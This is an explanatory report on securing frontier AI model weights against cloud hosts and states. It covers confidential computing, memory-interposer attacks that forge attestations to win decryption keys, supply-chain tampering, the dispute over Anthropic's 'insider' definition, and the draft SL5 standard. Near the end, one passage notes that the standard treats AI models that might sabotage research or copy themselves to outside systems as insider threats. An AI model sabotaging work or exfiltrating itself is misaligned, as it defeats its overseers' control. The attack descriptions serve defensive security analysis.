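On an eight-accelerator Hopper server, traffic between the accelerators stays unencrypted even in protected mode. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. But as of August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could use at most eight Blackwell accelerators, so a training run on 100,000 of them would need 12,500 virtual machines, and the developer would have to encrypt the traffic between them some other way.

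Rubin, the newest generation, protects a whole rack as a single security domain. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the domain in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack includes 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them. The same training run would need about 1,400 domains. NVIDIA also says supported systems run at up to 98 percent of normal speed. NVIDIA tested Blackwell by running a finished model, which puts less load on the network than training one across thousands of servers.

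Rubin's rack-wide protection still depends on a processor's confidential computing feature, in this case that of Nvidia's own Vera, Nvidia's Dion Harris said, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Rubin customers no longer have to rely on Intel or AMD for this, but they must trust Nvidia for both chips, much as AWS customers must trust AWS for both Trainium and Nitro.

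The GB200 systems that Oracle reportedly planned to buy for the Abilene site combine Blackwell accelerators with Grace, an earlier Nvidia processor. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed only certain Intel and AMD processors as supporting confidential computing on Blackwell. Unless Nvidia has since added Grace, OpenAI cannot use confidential computing on those machines. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but not Oracle, among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, though the list may be incomplete.

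In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for dedicated clusters. It lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers that belong to someone else, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and checks the whole software environment, and Nvidia describes the infrastructure provider as "outside the trusted boundary." Nvidia does not say on its product page whether this remains true if the provider's technicians open the server.

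AWS's promise for Trainium concerns what its operators can do through software. AWS has not made clear whether it encrypts the direct links between Trainium chips, and NCC Group's review of Nitro did not cover physical security. A developer comparing the two suppliers therefore has more information about Nvidia, although much of Nvidia's design is secret too. Gu and colleagues had to infer what some parts of the H100 do from patents and from the traffic between software and chip.

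### The attacks on processor memory

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail use it only to monitor the encrypted data passing through. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which lets an attacker access protected data through an address that should not lead to it.

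Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand equipment, and it worked on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. The figures for WireTap come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. SGX, in the table below, is an older Intel feature that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

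| Attack | What the researchers tested | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Servers with older DDR4 memory, including Intel's third-generation Xeon | "Low-cost," according to the paper's title | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel's attestation key and forged attestations; extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

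*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processor encrypts data *m* at address *a* with a key *K*, which gives the ciphertext

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*).

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times because none of the inputs to the encryption has changed. An observer who sees a repeated ciphertext knows that the data has repeated, and can gradually build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. This can be enough to recover a key that a program uses in a predictable way, though it doesn't break the encryption in general.

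Nvidia avoids this on the link between processor and accelerator by adding a number *n* that changes with every message:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *n*, *m*).

Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this on servers as it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

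Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem on existing chips. Intel (2025) repeated that its products are not meant to protect against such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that a software update could not change the encryption engine, so a fix would require new processors.

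This is partly defensible, because Intel and AMD sell these processors mainly for guarded data centers, where a stranger can't walk up to a server and fit a circuit board. But a developer adopts confidential computing partly because it doesn't want to trust the people inside the data center. Chuang and colleagues tell users in a poster that they "must ensure they trust their cloud," which removes much of the reason to use confidential computing.

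### How far the attacks reach accelerators

None of the three attacks read weights out of an accelerator. TEE.fail affected Nvidia's confidential computing indirectly, by defeating the check that comes before a developer releases its key.

Once Chuang and colleagues had an attestation key from one genuine, fully updated Intel processor, they could sign a false statement that any machine was running approved software in protected mode. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's check this way while running with no protection.

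A thief could use the same trick to steal weights without touching the accelerator. If the developer's key service accepted the false statement, it would send the key to an unprotected machine, where the thief could decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the thief could use a secondhand one instead of a processor from the developer's cluster.

A dedicated cluster offers a good defense against that last possibility, because the developer can list the identity of every processor in it and refuse to release keys to any other. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for processors in places known to be secure, and some cryptocurrency projects have started to adopt them. Even for a cluster with 200,000 processors, software can check the list in an instant. The thief would then have to get a key from a machine inside the building.

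In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and say that interposers on processor memory should not be able to leak data. But that memory belongs to the Intel or AMD processor, and both companies exclude interposers from the attacks they promise to protect against. The white paper came out two months before TEE.fail, and I would not rely on its claim about interposers now. The encrypted links to and between Nvidia's accelerators look stronger because they don't share the repeating-ciphertext weakness.

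None of these studies tested Vera, so its resistance to physical attacks is an open question. Its memory encryption would do better than Intel's and AMD's only if it avoided repeating ciphertexts.

Attestation keys can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. They exploited flaws in the chip's built-in security processor. A developer that relies on attestation is therefore assuming that no processor on its list of trusted processors has leaked its secret by any route, and it needs a quick way to remove an entire processor model from that list.

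### Accelerators that protect themselves

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that current accelerators fall short of SL5. It states that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell both depend on the processor's confidential computing. It also states that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This is slightly too strong, since Nvidia's white paper excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, but those are the attacks SL5 is concerned with.

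The main proposed remedy is to make the accelerator responsible for its own security. Weights would arrive encrypted from the developer's storage, and only the accelerator could decrypt them. Before doing so, it would block the rest of the server from accessing the part of its memory that will hold the decrypted weights. It would encrypt any output before restoring access. A thief with an interposer on the processor's memory would see only ciphertext for which the processor has no key, so the TEE.fail attack would be of little use.

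The accelerator would also need its own identity key, set during manufacturing, and would refuse to run any code without an approved signature. Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker might combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, suppose the accelerator will multiply the weights *W* by any matrix the server supplies, and will also return the result. If the server supplies the identity matrix *I*, the result is

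*W* × *I* = *W*,

and the accelerator has handed over the weights in two legitimate steps.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to prevent this. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer doesn't have to trust the processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. The other is to merge many small operations into larger programs, checked for leaks, so that the server can't select individual steps. Developers could do this without the chipmaker's help, but it would make their software more complicated. For research code that changes every day, the checking alone could be a serious burden.

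Even with these measures, the accelerator would hold unencrypted data while it calculates. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing circuits and memory, as well as the part that stores keys. The chip would detect attempts to open it and could respond by erasing its contents. Small security chips, such as those in bank cards, already use related techniques. Protecting an accelerator is a different engineering problem because it draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

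For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. The leaders ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance among possible priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

Developers can't add such features to a chip they already have. Thiergart and colleagues advise them to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, and warn that these features take years to develop. Anthropic could do this for future Trainium chips, but OpenAI's machines at Abilene will keep whatever protection they came with.

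### A technician, a provider and a state

How much physical access matters depends on who has it and for how long.

A technician alone with a rack for ten minutes would gain nothing from taking properly encrypted drives, and an accelerator loses its weights when unplugged. Installing an interposer is a more serious threat. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia* says TEE.fail takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel. WireTap took up to 45 minutes. The technician could perhaps install a device in ten minutes, but would probably need a second visit or an accomplice with access to the software. The cheap TEE.fail setup also used a logic analyzer, which is laboratory equipment that a colleague might notice in a rack.

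The equipment fits within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. What an amateur lacks is a reason to be in the building.

The developer can make it harder for a technician to fit an interposer by withholding every repaired server's keys until someone it trusts has looked inside. Fitting an interposer means removing a memory module, so the server has to go offline and will need its keys again afterward. In a cluster the size of Abilene's, inspectors would have about as much work as escorts, roughly 55 visits a day. Escorts would catch more because they can watch the technician work.

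A provider with months to work can do much more. It can take a server offline and report a fault, move it to a laboratory, and run any host software it chooses. If one accelerator in 20 breaks each year, a cluster of 400,000 gives the provider 20,000 broken ones a year to practice on. The high chance of destroying a chip protects the H100 from casual probing, but it matters much less to a provider with thousands to practice on.

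A broken accelerator contains no weights, but it may still contain its identity key, because Nvidia burns that key permanently into the chip. Someone who extracted the key could forge the accelerator's attestation as well as the processor's. None of the studies above extracted a key from an Nvidia chip. A cautious developer would still remove each broken accelerator from its approved list and watch the provider destroy the device.

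Oracle or Amazon seems unlikely to do any of this as a company, given what it would lose. The realistic threats are a state that recruits a small group of the provider's staff and a government that can give the provider orders. Either could get months of physical access even if the company's management didn't want to steal anything.

A state that alters parts before delivery is in the strongest position because it can finish before the developer's guards and inspectors see the machine. Intelligence agencies do this. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked document with photographs of US National Security Agency staff opening intercepted Cisco equipment to install surveillance devices.

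A change to a chip's circuits is far worse than a device added to a finished server, which an inspector can find. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses every other security mechanism. Attestation would not reveal the change, because the altered chip would have a genuine key and run genuine firmware, and its signed statement would therefore be correct.

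The draft standard calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. It also calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work. Testing those features would catch a fake or defective part, but it would miss a good back door, because the normal features would all still work.

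Sampling has another limit. If a state alters *k* servers and the developer inspects a random fraction *f* of the cluster, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Suppose a state has altered 10 servers out of 100,000, and inspectors always recognize an altered one. Inspecting 1 percent of the servers gives about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 90 percent chance, the developer would have to inspect more than 20,000. The state may need only one altered server to receive the right key.

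A state that tampers with hardware before delivery has to alter parts months in advance, often without knowing which servers will hold the weights, and it still has to get the stolen data out. Limiting outgoing traffic helps against a device that copies the weights, but much less against one that sends out a short key. Buying parts through several suppliers and assigning servers to jobs at random after they arrive would make the attack harder to plan. But a developer can't buy the same accelerator from a second manufacturer, so it has to trust the chipmaker and its factories more than any other supplier.

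## Whether a provider's staff count as insiders

The technician who services a server holding Claude's weights may work for Amazon rather than Anthropic. Developers often make separate promises about insiders and outsiders, so whether a promise covers a theft by the technician depends on whether the technician counts as an insider.

In this debate, "insider" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a developer's insiders are its own employees, and perhaps its contractors. In the broad sense, they are anyone with standing access to the systems that process the model weights, whoever employs them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a definition close to the broad one, covering anyone with authorized access to an organization's facilities, equipment or networks. RAND's 2024 report is ambiguous, because it gives company employees as one example of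 an insider threat but discusses almost nobody else.

A broad definition of "insider" weakens Anthropic's promise, because the promise makes an exception for insiders. Each extra person who counts as one is another possible thief whom Anthropic has not promised to stop. If a developer instead promised to stop insiders, a broad definition would strengthen the promise.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

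Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models, required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." If it could not show this, it had to restrict the model's release and its own further training.

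Anthropic named the attackers it had in mind, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programs that attack many targets without singling one out. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

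A footnote then excluded some insiders from the promise. Anthropic would defend against a "basic" insider, who has no access to systems that process weights. It would not promise to stop a "sophisticated" insider, who has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision, took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4.

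The effect of the exclusion depends on the definition:

| Who tries to steal the weights | If insiders are only Anthropic's staff | If insiders are all who have access to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic researcher who can request access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| An Anthropic salesperson with no such access | Covered | Covered |
| An Amazon technician working for a criminal gang | Covered | Excluded |
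| An Amazon executive who can get to the machines and wants the weights for Amazon | Covered, as corporate espionage | Excluded |
| An Amazon technician recruited by a state that is targeting Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |

The last row shows that the definition makes no difference for the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic did not promise to stop a determined state from recruiting someone at Amazon, whether or not that person counts as an insider, so the dispute is about criminals and rival companies.

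Most of the wording favors the narrow sense, in which a provider's staff are not insiders. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees." It justified the exclusion partly by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. Its rules for less capable models put vendors under "supply chain" and the insider risk program under "workforce." However, the footnote defines the two kinds of insider by their access to systems and does not mention who employs them.

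A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria even in a hosting partner's environment with different safeguards. This stopped Anthropic from exempting a model because Amazon hosted it, but the clause did not specify whether Amazon's staff were among the attackers.

### Habryka's argument and Anthropic's replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. He posted it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, and two people from Anthropic replied.

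Habryka's first premise was that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those of its hosts. He thought the exception for about ten highly capable groups did not cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because an executive who controls the building doesn't need an unknown software flaw. He also argued that if companies like Amazon and Google counted, far more than ten organizations would be as capable.

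Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered that the threat was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. He read "insider" broadly, citing CISA's definition. He also argued that grouping everyone with authorized access together is practical, because they are all hard to defend against and companies already have their own reasons to keep that group small and vetted.

Karnofsky thought the omission mattered little at the time. His main concern about models of that capability was terrorists working alone or in small groups, and a theft by Amazon would not give them a model. This is reasonable as an argument about the danger of biological weapons. But Anthropic's promise expressly covered corporate espionage, and his argument is a reason for leaving it out.

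The second premise was that Claude runs in ordinary data centers belonging to all three companies. Habryka inferred this from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. He doubted that Anthropic could watch the cameras in those buildings or obtain access logs that the provider could not alter. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He declined to discuss particular partners.

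Habryka had argued that Anthropic's standard required protection from the cloud company itself. Clinton instead responded to the charge that Anthropic used a weaker standard in the cloud, which Habryka had not made. Using the same standard everywhere doesn't protect against the cloud company if the standard excludes everyone with access to the machines from the threats it covers. When Habryka asked about this by email, Clinton also pointed to the May 2025 exclusion.

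In its February 2026 Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers of its models and its defenses, Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure run Claude Opus 4.6, which required ASL-3 protection. It listed only its versions for national security customers as running on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The list doesn't show what extra precautions the ordinary sites take.

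Habryka's third premise was that an executive could order a team to get physical access. The team might change the access logs, or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

Habryka agreed that the threat was not particularly likely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of stealing a competitor's weights, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would decide within a year that an attempt was worth the risk. Both numbers are guesses, and the second is not an estimate of how likely a successful theft is. Still, a constant risk of 6 percent a year would add up to about 27 percent over five years.

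The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a theft would be a felony, and that the cost of getting caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka replied with an example. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights raises its chance of having one by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03,

or 3 percent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft pays as long as getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value.

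The example makes theft look more attractive than it would be to the executives who would have to order it. Shareholders would get most of the gain, while the executives could go to prison. Executives do sometimes take such risks, and Habryka cited Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years. But Volkswagen was cheating on tests of its own cars, whereas a cloud company that stole from a customer would give every other customer a reason to leave.

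The fourth premise was that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. One participant objected that Amazon's Nitro system gives operators no way to read a customer's data, and that standing next to a machine is different from having access to it. Habryka answered that Nitro does not stop someone with unlimited access to the hardware. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on the measures data centers would need to make such theft much harder, and that most of these measures were not yet standard practice.

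Habryka has the stronger argument if the thief is the company itself, which can take a server to a laboratory or change the Nitro software. His opponent is right about an ordinary technician or a manager acting alone, who would have to get past colleagues, logs and controls. "Without too much difficulty" also overstates the evidence, since the published physical attacks did not read weights out of an AI chip.

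Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He did not think hosting Claude with these companies was especially reckless, and had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious, but he thought a written promise should mean something. He suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers or, failing that, stop using the word "insider" for the providers' staff, or at least define it.

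### How many people are sophisticated insiders

Habryka estimates that the broad definition makes 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. An exclusion for 3,000 people, many of whom Anthropic has never met, leaves a much larger gap in a security promise than the modest one left by an exclusion for 50 trusted researchers.

Karnofsky disputed the larger number. He thought people outside Anthropic would be a minority of the group, because he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. Habryka replied that authorization did not matter, because a thief by definition does something unauthorized and the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights. A data-center executive can get access to those systems without permission to see any weights.

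Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote differently. This amounts to a third definition, and it creates a problem for his first reply. If provider staff without that access are not sophisticated insiders, the exclusion doesn't apply to them, so Anthropic has promised to stop them.

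He accepted that consequence. In a later comment, he said the attackers Anthropic aims to protect against include partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

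| Definition of a sophisticated insider | Does the promise cover Amazon's technicians? | What Anthropic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee with access to systems that process weights | Yes | That its defenses work against a host's staff |
| Anyone with access to those systems | No | Nothing about the host's staff |
| Anyone authorized to access the weights | Yes, unless the host has authorized them | That unauthorized staff can't turn physical access into a copy |

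Answering for Anthropic, Clinton relied on the exclusion, while Karnofsky first relied on it and then claimed that the defenses work. Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. His reading does fit the text better, but whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how good its partners' controls are, and nobody outside those companies has the evidence.

Under the policy, Anthropic would resolve any unintentional ambiguity in the text by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. The company also said it would aim to clarify the ambiguity in the next update.

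The size of the excluded group also affects protection against outsiders. Another participant pointed out that criminals often break in through an insider's hacked account. If a company has weak defenses against 3,000 people with access, a gang needs to take over only one of their accounts. Anthropic's promise to protect against the gang would still apply, but it would be harder to keep.

### What Anthropic promises now

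Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

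Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no clause about partners' environments like the one in the 2025 version. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and reporting on them in its Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A hosting contract therefore gets an internal check, but the policy sets no separate standard for the host.

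Anthropic has moved the details of the promise into its Risk Reports. In February 2026, it again said that its ASL-3 protections cover corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, repeating the wording that Karnofsky had been unable to explain three months earlier, and it still did not define "insider."

Anthropic listed ten notable security controls in that report. Most restrict its own staff or someone who has stolen their credentials. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold them. Limits on outgoing data could also slow a thief who works for the host, but only if the thief has to send the weights through a network path that Anthropic controls. A technician could avoid that path by carrying out a drive or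 attaching a device. Anthropic said the threats it had analyzed included physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure, but none of the ten controls is specifically about a host's technicians.

Anthropic kept the same exclusions in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to a security specialist's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It acknowledged that its exposure grows as it adds computing from providers whose security varies in maturity. It also redacted caveats about six of the ten controls. Under the policy, Anthropic may withhold details to protect public safety or to honor contracts with other companies, so outsiders may never learn what a particular provider has agreed to.

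The people behind the April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview fit neither definition well. According to ai.rud.is, they were contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic, and they used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that worked for about two weeks. Anthropic had given them access to one part of its operation, which they used to enter another, but they were not its employees and had no access to systems that process weights.

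Anthropic uses "insider" more broadly when planning for the future. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that the industry guard against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access," which implies that some insiders are not employees. In its plan to monitor its own AI development, it also counts AI systems as insiders. Anthropic has not said whether it considers Amazon engineers insiders.

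The same recommendations would make an exception for rivals bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, which would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime with Anthropic, Anthropic could meet its own recommendation without protecting Claude's weights from either company, but it would still have to protect them from spies among the companies' staff.

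### OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links security requirements to how dangerous a model's abilities are. It calls for measures such as restricted access, monitoring and audits. It has no list of covered and excluded attackers like Anthropic's, so it neither explicitly excludes the staff of Microsoft or Oracle nor makes a definite promise about them. In 2024, OpenAI called more specifically for protection from a provider's staff, but presented it as a goal for future infrastructure.

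The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security measures roughly in line with RAND's levels, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. At SL3 and above, these include RAND's rule on suppliers as well as its concern with insiders. It then matters less who employs a technician, because the developer has to deal with the risk either way.

The question is also simpler for Google because it designs its own AI chips and runs many of its own data centers. A Google technician who services a machine running Gemini works for the company that developed the model, and so is an insider even in the narrow sense. Contractors and leased buildings complicate this, but Google doesn't depend on a competitor to host its main models.

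| Developer | How it describes the attackers | Where a host's staff stand |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lists groups that are covered and excluded | Disputed, because "insider" has no definition |
| OpenAI | Sets controls by the model's abilities | No explicit promise |
| Google | Refers to RAND's levels | Mostly its own staff; RAND's supplier rule applies to others from SL3 |

### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

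Habryka's argument is about companies with a reason to want the weights, and most large hosts have several interests in the developers they serve.

| Host | Developers it serves | Financial interest | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | Shareholder in Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Large shareholder in OpenAI; agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic | MAI |
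| Oracle | OpenAI | Partner in Stargate | No frontier model |

A host that has invested in a developer has a reason to protect it, because a public theft would reduce the value of the host's stake. If the host also has a competing model, it has a reason to look at the developer's weights. Google has both reasons with Anthropic, and its researchers could use the weights to study Claude's design and compare it with Gemini's. Oracle has much less use for stolen weights, and its revenue from Abilene depends on OpenAI's success.

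Individual employees may have different interests from their companies. An engineer on a host's own AI team might earn a promotion by using a rival's secrets, even if the theft would hurt the company. At Microsoft's Fairwater sites, OpenAI shares linked infrastructure with Microsoft's own AI team. A tenant in that position would want the host's model developers to have no access to the systems that run the tenant's models.

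Microsoft is an unusual case because it has a license to OpenAI's technology. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including model weights and the code for running them. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use or research, were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

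Microsoft therefore has little reason to steal a model it may already use. But a license also adds to the security problem, because Microsoft can have authorized copies that its own engineers handle. Some of those engineers would be sophisticated insiders by Karnofsky's last definition. OpenAI's security then depends on how well Microsoft protects its licensed copies, which a thief may find easier to reach than the one in OpenAI's research cluster.

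Habryka worried more about this kind of weakness at Microsoft than about the company's motives. In a postscript, he guessed, without confidence, that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and that many attackers less capable than a state could get Claude's weights from Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture gives the guess some support, though the board investigated Microsoft's email service, not its AI clusters.

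### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Government rules limited who could handle the department's data, so Microsoft had the engineers work through "digital escorts," US citizens with security clearances. An engineer would describe what needed fixing and supply the commands, and the escort would enter them.

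Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Some were former military personnel who had little programming experience and earned not much more than the minimum wage. One contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's engineers in China. An escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell.

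Microsoft said that its workers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Within days of ProPublica's report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had stolen data or planted harmful code.

None of the three definitions fits these engineers well. They were not the customer's employees, had no login and therefore no formal standing access, and were not authorized to read the data, yet they could decide what the machine would do. The escort met the usual tests for an insider, but often did not understand the commands he or she had the clearance to type.

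The arrangement also shows how a rule about staff can fail while everyone appears to follow it. The Defense Department had written requirements and far more bargaining power than most customers, yet when ProPublica asked, the department's information technology agency had trouble finding anyone who knew about the escorts. Under the same arrangement, a host could truthfully tell an AI developer that only vetted staff have access.

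There is no public evidence that Microsoft's engineers in China supported OpenAI's clusters. The Defense Department's citizenship rules don't automatically apply to commercial customers, who have to put any limits on remote support into their contracts. Amazon's Nitro design would reduce the danger from escorted support, because an escort can't enter a command that the system doesn't accept. It would not protect against an engineer abroad who contributes to the Nitro software.

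A contract could avoid the word "insider" and cover anyone who can, directly or through another person, touch the machines, send them commands, approve someone else's access or write the software they run. The host would have to identify these people by role, employer and country, and report changes. The list would probably be longer than Karnofsky expected, because it would include support engineers and programmers who have never entered the building.

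## What Security Level 5 requires of buildings, networks and staff

A contract that lists everyone who can reach a developer's model weights also needs rules for who may be on the list. The most detailed public rules are in the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for developers that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The standard covers staff, buildings and networks.

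### What the draft covers

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of a US nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology. Its co-leaders, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, wrote the standard with four of its staff. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-center companies, worked on the technical questions. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

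The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 unless developers change course, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology.

Security Level 5 is meant to protect against the most capable attacker on RAND's scale, a state with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that the state may have spent decades building its access. A spy could have joined a chip supplier before the AI developer existed.

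Security Level 5 is intended mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own research. Such a company would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so it could afford to keep them off the internet. The same rules would cost far more for a company that depends on revenue from public use of its newest model.

The draft also aims to protect research secrets and the data that goes into and out of models, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

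Version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, from March 2026, is incomplete. It covers measures that take years to arrange, such as constructing buildings, getting security features into chips and setting up a vetting program. These supplement a US government catalog of security controls, and later versions will add requirements based on the Pentagon's rules for classified cloud data. A cluster could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall short of SL5. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a page from a web copy of the draft, lists a June 4 update under the same version number.

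NIST, the government agency behind that catalog, has also started work on the security of AI data centers. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, analyzes threats and security gaps and gives basic recommendations.

### Networks, enclaves and code

Under the draft, a developer does all its work on protected models inside an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. This air gap defends against remote hackers, even those who know of software flaws that nobody else has found. It does not stop an attack that arrives on a drive or inside a new machine. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, most likely after someone carried it in on a USB stick.

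The SL5 Network can span several sites, including offices in cities, as long as every site meets the same rules. This matters for recruitment because, according to Thiergart's 2025 talk, frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Thiergart also asked whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. Under the draft, the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible part, so developers could not serve the public from it, but their own staff and AI systems could still use the models.

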